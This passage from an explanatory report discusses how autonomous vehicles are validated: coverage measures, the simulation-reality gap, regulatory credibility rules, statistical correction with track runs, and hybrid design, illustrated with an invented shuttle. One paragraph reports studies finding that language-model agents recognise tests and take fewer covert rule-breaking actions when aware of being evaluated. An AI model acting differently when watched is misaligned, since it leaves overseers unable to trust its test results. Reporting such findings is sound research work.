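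Li and colleagues concede that commercial autopilots are built with greater care, but argue that their results agree with what people have observed on real roads. That argument is rather weak, because testing four open-source programs cannot show how a commercial one would perform. The study is more convincing as evidence that a fairly simple calculation can find serious faults, and commercial developers could run the same tests on their own systems.

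### Measuring how much the tests have covered

Software testers can report the percentage of a program's code that their tests execute. Sifakis and Harel point out that it is unclear how to define a similar ratio for an autonomous system, because nobody has a complete list of requirements and scenarios to derive it from.

Developers have often given the number of simulated miles instead. Li and colleagues refer to a 2019 report that Waymo had driven 10 billion miles in simulation. Sifakis and Harel object that not all simulated miles are equally effective, so a low accident rate per simulated mile proves little until the developer explains how simulated miles relate to real ones. The invented shuttle supports this objection. Plain sampling of 10 million crossings produces about 1,000 dangerous emergences, while importance sampling produces 950 in 1,900 crossings. The first test covers more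 than 5,000 times as many miles but provides hardly any more information about emergences.

The objection is weaker if the simulated miles are a random sample from a realistic model of traffic. Estimating the failure rate from such a sample doesn't require a separate measure of coverage, because the margin of error already allows for rare events the sample missed. But a company that reports only its total mileage has not shown that its miles were sampled this way.

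Li and colleagues suggest that, under any coverage measure, two sets of tests with the same coverage should give roughly the same assessment of the system. Mileage fails this condition because a million miles on an empty road and a million miles past parked vans could give very different results.

One alternative is to divide each variable into intervals and count how many combinations the tests cover. This is easy to explain, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. Five variables with ten intervals each give 100,000 combinations, and ten variables give 10 billion. The result also depends on the size of the intervals. Li and colleagues first tested Apollo in steps of 40 m, and it behaved safely with the approaching car at 80 m and at 120 m. A tester who stopped there could have reported complete coverage and missed the collisions at 90 m. Li and colleagues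 found them by using smaller steps around changes in behaviour, but this method could still miss a failure between two tests with the same outcome.

Sifakis and Harel suggest grouping scenarios by the interactions between road users. For example, any three vehicles following one another in a lane interact in the same way under the traffic rules, so a test of one such group could stand for others with close enough distances and speeds. This greatly reduces the number of tests, but someone has to decide what counts as close enough.

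Li and colleagues' proposal reduces the number further. They divide a journey into a sequence of simple situations and test only the most critical cases in each. This relies on what they call the principle of rationality, that a system that passes a harder test should also pass easier ones. For example, a system that can merge when the approaching car is 95 m away should also be able to merge when it is 150 m away. They also rely on a separate proof that safe behaviour in each situation makes the whole journey safe, provided that the autopilot satisfies certain assumptions.

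Li and colleagues' own tests contradict this principle. When Apollo approached the main road at 15 m/s, it merged safely in most tests with the other car 65 to 80 m away but waited in most tests with the car 90 to 150 m away. In other tests, an autopilot was safe in a harder case and unsafe in an easier one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such anomalies make systematic testing extremely difficult, and they conclude that developers should design autopilots to behave rationally and repeatably. This advice is sensible, but until a developer has shown that a system behaves this way, we cannot infer from its success in the critical cases that it will succeed in the rest.

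Developers can also check their scenarios against events from an independent source, as Waymo did with the simulated collisions derived from its road tests. This produces a list of specific gaps to fill without defining the whole scenario space. It works only while the source keeps supplying new events, and it will not reveal a hazard missing from both the scenarios and the source. For the shuttle, the operator could record every emergency stop in the first months of service and publish the share that matched no scenario in the test collection.

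## Testing whether the simulation predicts reality

Every failure rate calculated so far for the invented shuttle is a rate for the simulated shuttle, and it applies to the real one only as far as the two behave alike. Engineers call the difference between what happens in simulation and in the corresponding real situation the reality gap. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that this gap can spoil a test result in two ways. A simulation that is more benign than reality creates false confidence, because the vehicle passes tests that it would fail on the road. A simulation can also create false alarms, where engineers waste time on failures that do not recur in reality.

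Both errors are easy to produce with the shuttle. The real vehicle slows at 5 m/s² and needs 15 m to stop from 10 m/s. If the simulated brakes achieve 5.5 m/s², the simulated shuttle stops in about 14.1 m. When a pedestrian steps out 14.5 m ahead, the simulated shuttle stops in time but the real one hits her. If instead the simulated brakes are accurate but the simulator renders low sun with too much glare, the perception network might detect the pedestrian two cycles late. The simulated shuttle would then need 17 m to stop and would hit a pedestrian 16 m ahead whom the real one would have avoided.

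False confidence is more dangerous for the pedestrian, but false alarms also do harm. A developer who retrains the network to cope with unrealistic glare may make it perform worse in ordinary light, and engineers who have investigated several failures that occurred only in simulation may dismiss a real one.

### Credibility for one use

Credibility is justified confidence that a simulation is accurate enough for one stated use, so nobody can certify a simulator as credible in general. For example, a simulator with crude images can be accurate enough for testing a braking rule that receives the pedestrian's position directly, but it is not accurate enough for testing the network that detects the pedestrian in those images.

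*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union, likewise bases the amount of scrutiny on how severe the consequences for human safety could be and how much influence the simulated results have. Some models need a full credibility assessment, some need none, and the assessor decides about the rest. The shuttle's braking model would need a full assessment, while a model that predicts whether the shuttle keeps to its timetable would probably need none.

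An assessment starts from a claim that a test could refute. "The simulator is realistic" is too vague to test. A better claim for the shuttle would be that when an adult walks out from behind a parked van 8 to 20 m ahead, in dry daylight, with the shuttle travelling at up to 10 m/s, the simulation predicts the shuttle's stopping position to within 1 m.

The developer then validates each model separately. The developer can compare the brake model with track measurements, the simulated images with recordings from the real sensors, and the simulated pedestrians' movements with films of real streets. Separate checks matter because errors in different models can cancel out. For example, a simulator might give the shuttle a delay of 0.6 seconds instead of 0.5, and a braking deceleration of 5.5 m/s² instead of 5. It would then predict a stopping distance of 15.1 m instead of 15 from 10 m/s, 5.3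 m instead of 5.0 from 5 m/s, and 29.5 m instead of 30 from 15 m/s. A developer who compared only complete stops from 10 m/s would miss both errors.

Models that pass individual tests can still give wrong results when combined, so the next step is to compare whole simulated and real runs of the same scenario. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by Daza and colleagues that did this. They used the same planning and control software to follow a path in the CARLA simulator and on a real road. They then measured the agreement between signals such as steering angle, distance from the path and sideways acceleration, using the Pearson correlation and the maximum normalised cross-correlation.

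Those measures can miss errors that matter in a safety test. The Pearson correlation is unaffected by a constant offset or scaling, so simulated braking that is always 20% too strong could correlate perfectly with real braking. The maximum cross-correlation is calculated by shifting one signal in time to best match the other, which removes any constant delay. At 10 m/s, the shuttle travels 3 m during a delay of 0.3 seconds. The distance in metres between the simulated and real stopping points would be a better measure.

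Even a well-validated model has uncertain inputs. Suppose repeated measurements give a delay of 0.4 to 0.6 seconds for the shuttle and a deceleration of 4.5 to 5.5 m/s². Its stopping distance from 10 m/s could then be from 13.1 to 17.1 m. If a simulated run uses the central values and ends with the shuttle 1 m short of the pedestrian, the developer should not count it as a pass, because the real shuttle could need 2 m more to stop.

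The EU regulation requires manufacturers to estimate the uncertainty in the input data, the model's parameters and the model's structure, work out how it affects the results, and add safety margins accordingly. They must also try to separate variation that nobody can remove, such as day-to-day differences in grip, from uncertainty that further measurement would reduce.

Finally, the developer states the range in which the simulation is valid, called its envelope in the regulation. A simulated run with a child, a wet road or a speed of 12 m/s would fall outside the shuttle's envelope, so it could suggest what to investigate but would not be evidence that the shuttle is safe. The developer also needs to consider untested conditions inside the envelope. If the braking model is accurate when the shuttle brakes from 5 and from 10 m/s, it is very likely accurate from 7 m/s, but the same reasoning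 does not hold for a perception network, because its errors can change abruptly with the colour of a person's coat.

### What comparisons with reality have found

Lambertenghi and colleagues selected 235 studies of the reality gap from 4,195 publications. Of these, 76% try to reduce the gap, mostly by making scenarios, traffic or sensor data more realistic, and 94% report some procedure for measurement or validation. But only 61 (26%) report metrics from more than one of four families: how well the sensor data match, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and whether the outcome is safe.

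A study can therefore show that its images look more like real ones without showing that the vehicle passes and fails the same tests in simulation as in reality. The count is a crude measure, since one well-chosen metric may be enough for a narrow claim, and a study with metrics from all four families may still not establish which discrepancy changed the test result. The review also distinguishes real data used to build a simulation from real data used to evaluate it, a distinction developers could adopt at once. If the shuttle's developer reconstructs the crossing from last month's recordings, a close match with those same recordings is little evidence that the simulation will predict what happens next month.

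In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues compared safety outcomes in simulation with those on a test track. They described scenarios in the Scenic language, ran them in the LGSVL simulator with the Apollo driving software, and repeated selected cases with a real car at a test facility. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, while 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track.

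The car behaved unsafely about nine times as often in cases the simulation had flagged as in cases it had cleared, which makes the results useful for choosing track tests. They give less support for skipping track tests, because about one in 15 of the cleared cases turned out to be unsafe. Limited track time keeps such experiments small, and this one tested a single vehicle, so the percentages do not carry over to other systems.

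Simulators also disagree with one another. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2021), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. A search program found weaknesses in the system in both. When the researchers ran the same scenarios in each, however, the results differed noticeably in which safety violations occurred and in how the cars and pedestrians moved. Where the two simulators disagree about a violation, at least one must be wrong about the real system, and the comparison cannot show which. Borg and colleagues recommend using several simulators, which is a cheap way to find doubtful results. (Flaky simulators, which disagree with themselves, make the gap harder to measure but are a separate fault.)

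*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2022) compared a small physical self-driving car with a detailed virtual copy and found important differences between them. In some test configurations, the simulated results still carried over to the physical car, and in others the driving network's uncertainty in simulation helped predict what would happen in reality. This suggests reserving physical tests for the configurations that transfer badly. Because the study used a small model car, developers would have to check which configurations transfer to a full-size vehicle before relying on its findings.

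### The same output from different evidence

A simulated run and a track run can agree on the outcome by luck. Suppose the shuttle's network recognises the simulated woman by an unnaturally sharp outline that the renderer draws around people, and recognises the real woman on the track by her shape. The results match, but the simulated tests haven't checked whether the network can recognise her by shape, so they will not predict what happens when her shape is hard to see.

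Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, have proposed a way to detect this, called decisive-feature fidelity. For each image, an optimisation program looks for a small alteration that shifts the network's output by a set amount. The size of the alteration at each pixel forms a map *M* of the parts of the image that decided the output. The program computes one map for a real image and one for its synthetic counterpart, averages both over a coarse grid of *n* cells, and takes the mean squared difference:

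*D* = (1/*n*) Σ (*M*_real − *M*_synthetic)²

A low *D* means the network relied on similar parts of the two images. A second version of the method groups the pixels by what they show, such as road or sky, so an engineer can see which kind of object gained or lost influence.

The study used street images from KITTI, a set of recorded drives, and Virtual KITTI 2, a computer-generated copy that follows the same camera path frame by frame. Ten image generators produced synthetic counterparts. Three fixed networks then processed the real and synthetic images. One predicted a steering angle, one marked the drivable area, and one marked the lane lines. For all three, neither similar outputs nor similar appearance reliably indicated a low *D*. Rank correlations were at most weak and were inconsistent across networks.

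Some of that could be noise, because the maps come from an optimisation that is sensitive to its settings. Safaei and colleagues therefore built a test case with a known difference in mechanism. Their method detected the difference, but a comparison of outputs did not. The main pattern also held on two street scenes that the generators had not seen in training, although both came from the same collection.

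The practical value of *D* is still uncertain. None of the three networks detects pedestrians, and the benchmark consists of still images, so it cannot show whether a high *D* leads to more driving mistakes. Values of *D* are not comparable between networks, so they cannot share a pass mark. Safaei and colleagues found no advantage in using *D* as feedback to improve the generators. They present the method as a diagnostic aid and say that it cannot certify safety on its own. For the shuttle, a high *D* in images of the crossing would be a good reason to test the crossing on the track.

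### Test tracks have a reality gap too

Track tests serve as the reference for a simulation, but a track also imitates the street. A padded dummy on a rail stands in for the pedestrian, and nozzles produce the rain.

Testers usually describe artificial rain by the intensity set on the machine, which can differ considerably from the intensity produced. Xia and colleagues cite calibration measurements at CARISSMA, a test centre with an outdoor rain installation, where settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm per hour produced averages of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm per hour. At PAVIN, a fog and rain facility, a setting of 17 mm per hour produced 19, and a setting of 175 produced 139. If a developer tuned simulated rain at 50 mm per hour to match the effects measured at CARISSMA's 50 mm per hour setting, the simulated rain would be much too weak.

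The size and spread of the drops in artificial rain may also affect the results. In one earlier experiment, the number of laser pulses a lidar received back from a target fell as the artificial rain increased, then partly recovered at the highest setting of 120 mm per hour. The experimenters attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles, which had altered the size and spread of the drops. The recovery is therefore not evidence that lidar works better in very heavy rain.

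Xia and colleagues propose to describe each path through artificial rain by the natural rainfall it best represents, with a margin of error and a score for how realistic the drops are. They measured 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 m and found that the rain was uneven even there. One of the two paths they preferred corresponded to natural rain of 11.54 ± 0.31 mm per hour. They also compared the lidar's response in the artificial rain with its response in real rain. A simulator is assessed by the same procedure. The measurements come from one small rain field, but any developer can take the basic precaution of measuring the rain instead of relying on the equipment's setting.

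### Correcting the shuttle's failure rate

In simulation, the invented shuttle hits the person in 10% of dangerous emergences from behind a parked van. Suppose that the developer takes 20 of these simulated failures and 20 simulated passes, each chosen at random, and repeats them on a track with a dummy. Twelve of the 20 failures recur (60%), and one of the 20 passes turns into a failure (5%). The corrected failure rate is

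0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.105

or 10.5%. The table applies the same percentages to 1,000 dangerous emergences.

| | Would fail on the track | Would pass on the track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Passes in simulation | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

The simulated failure rate of 10% is close to the real rate of 10.5% only because the 40 false alarms nearly cancel the 45 missed failures. Whether the simulation is credible depends on what the developer uses it for. It estimated the overall rate well, by luck, but it is a poor guide to which failures need repair, because it missed 45 of the 105 real ones (43%). If the developer repaired every failure that the simulation found, the shuttle would still hit someone in about 4.5% of dangerous emergences.

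The table also shows why the agreement rate alone is a bad summary. Simulation and track results agree in 915 of 1,000 cases, but a simulator that passed every run, and so predicted no failures, would still agree in 895.

Forty track runs leave the corrected rate very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for one failure in 20 is about 0.1% to 25%, and this alone allows a corrected rate anywhere from about 6% to about 28% (0.06 + 0.90 × 0.25 at the upper end). The interval for 12 recurrences out of 20 is even wider, from 36% to 81%, but it moves the corrected rate only between about 8% and 13%, because only a tenth of the emergences fail in simulation.

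With these percentages, the best division of 40 track runs is about 32 simulated passes and eight simulated failures, although engineers tend to choose failures because they are the interesting cases. If the developer repeated 100 simulated passes on the track and five failed, the upper end of the interval would fall from 25% to about 11%, and the highest corrected rate consistent with it would fall from 28% to 16%.

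These figures hold only if the engineers choose the passes at random. If they picked passes in which the shuttle had stopped with plenty of room, they would probably see no failures and learn little about the close calls. They could sample more close calls, but they would then have to weight the results, as in importance sampling.

### Combining a few real trials with many simulated ones

Statisticians have turned this kind of correction into a general method. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for problems in which true measurements are scarce and predictions are plentiful, and in testing, the simulator supplies the predictions. Let *f* be 1 if a run fails in simulation and 0 if it passes, and let *y* be the same for the real run. The tester simulates a large number *N* of situations and also stages a small number *n* of them for real. The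 estimated failure rate is

(1/*N*) Σ *f* + (1/*n*) Σ (*y* − *f*)

with the first sum over the simulated runs and the second over the pairs. The first term is precise but may be biased, and the second estimates the bias.

Suppose the shuttle's developer stages 200 randomly chosen dangerous emergences and the results follow the pattern in the table. The simulated shuttle fails 20 of them and the real shuttle fails 21, including 12 that the simulation predicted and nine that it missed. The correction is 1/200, or 0.005, so the estimate is again 10.5%. Disagreements in both directions widen the confidence interval, even when they cancel in the average.

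How much track time this saves depends on how well the simulation predicts individual runs. With the shuttle's figures, the formula above needs about 90 paired runs to match the precision of 100 track runs without simulation. A refinement multiplies *f* by a weight in both sums, so that a poor simulator has less influence. With the best weight, here 0.55, about 71 paired runs are enough. If *ρ* is the correlation between simulated and real outcomes, the saving cannot exceed *ρ*², however many simulations the developer runs. For the shuttle, *ρ* is 0.54, which gives a saving of 29%. The developer would need a correlation of about 0.71 to halve the track runs and about 0.95 to cut them by 90%.

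Published savings are of a similar size. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies prediction-powered inference to learned programs that control robot arms. It uses confidence intervals that remain valid for small samples, and reports that similar precision took roughly 20 to 25% fewer physical trials. *Leveraging Correlation Across Test Platforms for Variance-Reduced Metric Estimation* (Luo and colleagues, 2025) applies the weighted version to driving and to four-legged robots.

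A saving of a quarter is useful, but a few dozen trials still cannot prove that a failure rate is very low. If the developer drew 200 crossings at random from ordinary service, where about one in 100,000 ends in a collision, the real and simulated runs would almost certainly contain no collisions, and the correction would be zero whether or not the simulator was accurate. The method works for the shuttle because the developer first restricted it to dangerous emergences. It also corrects only for differences between the simulation and the track, so if real pedestrians are harder to see than the dummy, the estimate will still contain that error.

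Testing in simulation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in a test as it does in service, but software agents built on large language models may not. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave such models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.92 for a human baseline. Models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found evidence that recognising a test changes behaviour. Models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, when their reasoning showed awareness of a test. The *International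 AI Safety Report 2026* states that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from deployment. An obviously artificial test of these agents can therefore create false confidence even if it reproduces the task perfectly, so testers have to make the surroundings convincing and compare the results with records of real use.

### What regulators require of virtual test tools

The EU regulation would apply to the invented shuttle because it covers fully automated vehicles that carry passengers in a predefined area. Part 4 of its third annex, on virtual testing, sets out a process but no general accuracy figure. The manufacturer chooses how to compare the simulation with reality, sets the threshold for agreement, justifies that threshold for the purpose of the test, and shows that the simulation meets it.

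Before that comparison, the manufacturer has to verify the simulation program itself by checking the code for logical and numerical flaws, estimating rounding and similar errors, and running a sensitivity analysis to find the parameters that most affect the results. For the shuttle's stop from 10 m/s, an extra 0.1 seconds of delay adds 1 m, whereas an extra 0.1 m/s² of deceleration removes only 0.2 m, so the developer should measure the delay especially carefully. Models with random elements must have a known variance and must give identical results when rerun. The second requirement would exclude many of the flaky simulators described earlier unless their developers repaired them.

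Much of the text concerns record-keeping. The manufacturer must store every version of the toolchain that produced data for certification, trace each result to the version and set-up that produced it, and document the data used for calibration and validation. It must also show that the people who validate and use the simulation are competent. (The text is ambiguous about whether the authority may overrule the manufacturer on that competence.) The manufacturer records all of this in a "simulation handbook" and keeps it up to date for as long as it uses the simulation.

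This is a useful checklist for a developer with good intentions, but it has several gaps that a developer with a weak simulator could exploit. Validation may consist of "one or more" of four types of comparison, from separate models to the integrated system, so the text does not clearly oblige a manufacturer to compare complete runs. The authority must assess the documents, but it only "may" carry out physical tests of the complete tool. Another clause requires enough validation scenarios to ensure that the toolchain performs in the same manner outside the range they cover. No finite set of scenarios can ensure that, and the requirement is hard to reconcile with the sensible idea of a limited envelope. This paragraph describes the provisions as adopted in 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026.

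The UN rules on automated driving, adopted in June 2026, also require credibility without setting a single standard of accuracy. Manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the January draft also applied this requirement to track and real-world testing. This is better than a rule covering only software, as the artificial rain example shows. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft did not set a single clear-cut measure of performance.

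GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulation, reports that an amendment proposed shortly before the vote added a paragraph to the global text requiring manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. This paragraph reflects the principle that a simulation's credibility is specific to one use. How strictly authorities apply the requirement will depend partly on the accompanying guidance. A version described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) explains simulation credibility with examples, and its drafters planned to revise it for a meeting in September 2026.

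Virtual testing is spreading to other vehicle rules. A UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains. In May 2026, a workshop favoured using the text on automated driving as the basis for introducing virtual testing more widely. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) lists matters the participants still had to agree on, including uncertainties, safety margins, credibility levels and auditors' skills.

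It makes sense to leave the accuracy threshold open because a single legal figure would suit hardly any use. A tolerance of 1 m, for example, would be far too loose for parking and needlessly strict for a timetable. But this lets the company under test propose its own pass mark, and an authority can challenge it only if its staff understand the simulation about as well as the company does. Regulators could narrow this advantage without setting a universal threshold by requiring every manufacturer to report how many simulated passes it repeated in reality, who selected them and how many failed. For the shuttle, the report would show 20 simulated passes, chosen at random, of which one failed in reality, and an assessor could see that 20 is too few to rule out a failure rate of 28%.

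## Dividing the work between learned and engineered components

Developers train a neural network to detect pedestrians for the invented shuttle because nobody has written reliable rules for the task by hand. Such rules would have to detect a woman standing at the kerb from millions of pixel values, and keep working when she opened an umbrella. Engineers can write the braking calculation by hand, however, because the formula for the shuttle's stopping distance fits on one line and can be checked for every speed the shuttle can reach. A network trained to brake would replace that formula with a huge set of numbers that nobody can read.

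Sifakis and Harel base their case for hybrid design on this contrast. They argue that open environments are too complex for engineering that relies purely on explicit models, and that end-to-end learning lacks both explanations and rigorous validation methods. They therefore recommend learned components for perception and model-based ones for decisions, and they expect designers to trade some performance for trustworthiness.

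Purely learned and purely engineered systems both have serious gaps, and a hybrid can have gaps too. The hybrid shuttle still depends on its network to detect the woman, and no proof about the braking rule helps if the network misses her. Sifakis and Harel accept this and propose "relative verification", in which engineers verify the engineered parts on the assumption that the learned parts are correct. Somebody must then define "correct" for a network, presumably as a probability of acceptable output, and find evidence that the network meets that definition.

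### The case for learning everything

An end-to-end system uses a single model to map sensor data to a trajectory, so training can adjust every part of it for good driving. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) gives this as the main attraction, along with human-like behaviour in complex scenes and the promise of better performance with more data. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) notes that the rule-based path planning common in modular systems often adapts poorly to the variety of real driving.

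A modular design also loses information wherever one part passes its output to the next. Suppose the woman at the kerb waves a friend across. An object list would record a stationary pedestrian but omit the gesture, unless an engineer had thought to include it. An end-to-end model has no such list, so nobody has to decide in advance which details matter.

Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems that they say can reason like humans, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Wayve also argues that a learned driver can move to new cities and vehicles without detailed maps.

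Waymo disagrees. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety requirements at its scale of operation. He argued that even the largest models sometimes produce false outputs, and that the results cannot be undone in a car. Waymo's experience gives his claim some weight, but the company published no measurements of the systems it had tried. It also has a commercial interest, because a standard based on long experience and large amounts of driving data favours the company with the most of both.

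### The steps of a hybrid design

A hybrid design flow produces evidence at every step, well before the finished vehicle reaches a test track. The table shows such a flow for the invented shuttle.

| Step | Decision for the shuttle | Evidence from this step |
|---|---|---|
| Allocate goals | Braking, manoeuvres and the timetable become separate tasks with their own deadlines | A record that links each safety goal to a component |
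| Choose what to learn | A network recognises people, and written rules control the brakes | Reasons for each choice |
| Define the interface | The network supplies a list of objects with positions, speeds and margins of error | Conditions that engineers can test on both sides |
| Set data requirements and train | The images must include wheelchairs, prams and low sun | A record of what the data contain and lack |
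| Test each part | The network processes new images, and engineers analyse the braking rule | Error rates for the network and proofs for the rule |
| Integrate | The whole shuttle runs in simulation and then on a track | Failures that appeared in no single part |
| Feed failures back | Engineers change the data, the model or the requirement | The cause of each failure and the tests repeated after the repair |

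Sifakis and Harel sort goals into three groups by time scale. Short-term goals, such as avoiding a collision or following a path, have strict deadlines, but engineers can usually state them precisely and meet them with established control theory. Medium-term goals are manoeuvres, such as passing a parked van or joining a main road. These are the hardest of the three because they have to be safe even though other road users are unpredictable. Long-term goals, such as finishing the route on time or saving energy, leave more freedom in how to meet them.

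This leads to a hierarchy of controllers, each with a suitable map. The timetable needs only the road network, while manoeuvres need lanes, junctions and traffic rules. To avoid collisions, the shuttle must continuously update a detailed picture of its surroundings. Engineers can then verify each level separately.

Coordinating the levels is harder. If the shuttle is running late, the top level may request more speed, the middle level may plan to overtake the van, and the bottom level may brake because the woman has stepped out. The design has to ensure that braking takes priority and that the upper levels then revise their plans. The US standards institute NIST advocated this type of hierarchy in its 4D/RCS reference architecture, but Sifakis and Harel say it is unclear whether anyone has fully applied it beyond modest demonstrations.

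Waymo's driving system, which relies heavily on learning, has a similar division by time scale. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes one component that combines camera, lidar and radar data for rapid reactions, and another that interprets rare scenes. The second is a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text. If a vehicle is on fire beside an otherwise clear lane, the model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. Waymo says such models are too slow for real-time control.

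### Manoeuvres that are safe by design

The middle level is where an engineered solution would be most valuable, and Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, have worked one out mathematically. They reduce driving to three kinds of situation: following a road, merging and crossing. Each has its own control policies. When merging or crossing, the vehicle starts in a caution phase, in which it can always stop before the danger zone, and enters a progress phase only when a clearance condition holds. At a yield sign, the condition is the one that fixed the safe gap in Apollo's merging tests:

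*Vt* + *B*(*V*) ≤ *d*

Here *d* is the approaching car's distance from the meeting point, *V* is the speed limit on its road, *t* is the time the waiting vehicle needs to get through, and *B*(*V*) is the car's stopping distance at that speed. Suppose the invented shuttle needs 4 seconds to join a road with a limit of 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). A car at that speed covers 55.6 m in 4 seconds and needs another 19.3 m to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s², so the shuttle may go if the car is at least 75 m away.

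Bozga and Sifakis prove that, in the model, if all vehicles start in a safe state and follow these policies, they will never collide or break the traffic rules. The result holds for any number of vehicles and any map that meets certain conditions. This is much stronger than a test result because it covers every combination of vehicles.

The guarantee assumes that a separate perception module supplies an accurate map of the surroundings. It also assumes that stretches of ordinary road separate the junctions, that speed limits don't rise on the approach to a junction, and that a vehicle never loses sight of road it could see a moment earlier. Fog would break the last assumption. The only obstacles in the model are vehicles and traffic signals, so the theorem does not cover the woman at the crossing. Bozga and Sifakis had not yet implemented the method, and they named simulation as the next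 step.

The policies would be a good starting point for the shuttle at junctions. The shuttle's developer would have to extend them to pedestrians and find out how often each assumption fails on its route.

### Choosing what to learn and what to pass on

A sensible approach is to train a component when examples are plentiful but nobody can write down how to do the task, and to engineer it when a short rule is enough. Predicting what pedestrians will do falls between these cases. A network may be good at guessing whether a pedestrian will cross, while an engineer can set an upper limit on how far that person could move in one second. An autonomous shuttle could use the network's guess to brake smoothly and the engineered limit to decide whether it must brake at all.

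The interface between learned and engineered components needs as much care as the components themselves. If an object list contains only "car, 80 m", the planner cannot allow for error. *IDDMBSE* (Baras, Damera and colleagues, 2026) adds a margin using conformal prediction, a statistical method that measures a network's errors on labelled examples not used in training, then picks a margin large enough to cover a chosen share of those errors. With 199 examples and a target of 95%, the margin is the 190th smallest error.

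Suppose this gives the shuttle a margin of 6 m on the distance to an approaching car. It must treat a car reported at 80 m as 74 m away, which is less than the required 75 m, so it waits. The margin makes the shuttle wait for gaps that are 6 m longer, or about 0.4 seconds at 50 km/h. This slightly reduces performance but lets engineers analyse the decision.

The 95% is an average over all conditions. If a tenth of the examples come from dusk, the margin could cover 99% of errors in daylight and only 60% at dusk and still meet the target. The guarantee also requires that the examples resemble the situations the vehicle will meet, which depend partly on how the planner drives. Baras and colleagues therefore collect their examples by running perception and planning together in simulation, which leaves the reality gap as a possible source of error. They enlarge the box that the network draws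 around each detected object, so the margin cannot compensate for objects the network fails to detect.

Small errors can also grow as they pass from one part to the next. Suppose the shuttle's network can misplace a pedestrian by up to 0.3 m, and the prediction program estimates her speed from two positions half a second apart. If both positions are wrong by 0.3 m in opposite directions, the speed is wrong by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 m/s. Her predicted position two seconds later can then be wrong by 0.3 + 2 × 1.2 = 2.7 m, enough to put her on the pavement when she will be in the road. This can happen even though perception meets its specification and the prediction program's arithmetic is correct. The interface should therefore limit errors in speed as well as position, and engineers have to work backwards from the braking decision to find the limits.

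### Assuring the learned parts

AMLAS, which the University of York published in 2021, is a procedure for assuring a learned component within a larger system. Its six stages are defining the component's safety role, setting its requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, the developer produces evidence and a written argument that the evidence is sufficient.

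For the shuttle, the process would start from the half-second between a person stepping out and the brakes taking effect. If the brakes and the computer need 0.2 seconds of that, the network has 0.3 seconds, or three cycles, to recognise a person. The developer turns this into a measurable requirement, such as detecting an adult within 20 m in at least one of any three consecutive images, and specifies the conditions in which it must hold. Under AMLAS, the developer then checks whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Verification uses data the training team has not seen, so that the team cannot adjust the network to the test.

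AMLAS does not supply pass marks, and its usefulness depends on having a component with a limited function. A team can test the requirement "detect an adult within 20 m". If one network does all the driving, its safety requirement is close to "drive safely", and the developer again faces an incomplete specification.

### Retraining and the evidence it undermines

When the integrated shuttle fails a test, its engineers have to find out what to change. If it brakes late for a person with a pram, the training data may contain too few prams. If it stops 2 m beyond the predicted point, the braking model is probably wrong. If it obeys every rule but still frightens people at the crossing, the requirement needs changing. Separate components make the cause easier to find because engineers can inspect the data passed between them.

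Retraining the network to fix the pram problem can make it worse at something else, so the developer must check all its earlier results again. A hybrid design reduces the work that has to be repeated. If the analysis of the clearance condition assumes a distance error of at most 6 m, the developer must show that the new network still meets that limit, but does not have to redo the analysis. An end-to-end system has no comparable part that can be left alone after retraining.

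The issue is pressing because developers retrain their models constantly. Waymo's cycle begins with a program called the Critic, which flags poor driving in records of its driverless trips. Engineers generate better alternatives, train the driving model on them and test the result in simulation. Waymo says it deploys the new version only after confirming, under its safety framework, the absence of unreasonable risk. The company trains large "teacher" models, then trains smaller "student" models to imitate them, because the large ones cannot run on a car. A teacher's test results do not automatically apply to its student, so the students need their own tests.

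Waymo derives the driving model, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model. This saves work and lets an improvement in one benefit the others, but all three could share a blind spot. If the foundation model has never learned to recognise a kind of hazard, the car may drive into it, the simulator may leave it out and the Critic may not flag it.

### A tool chain for both kinds of component

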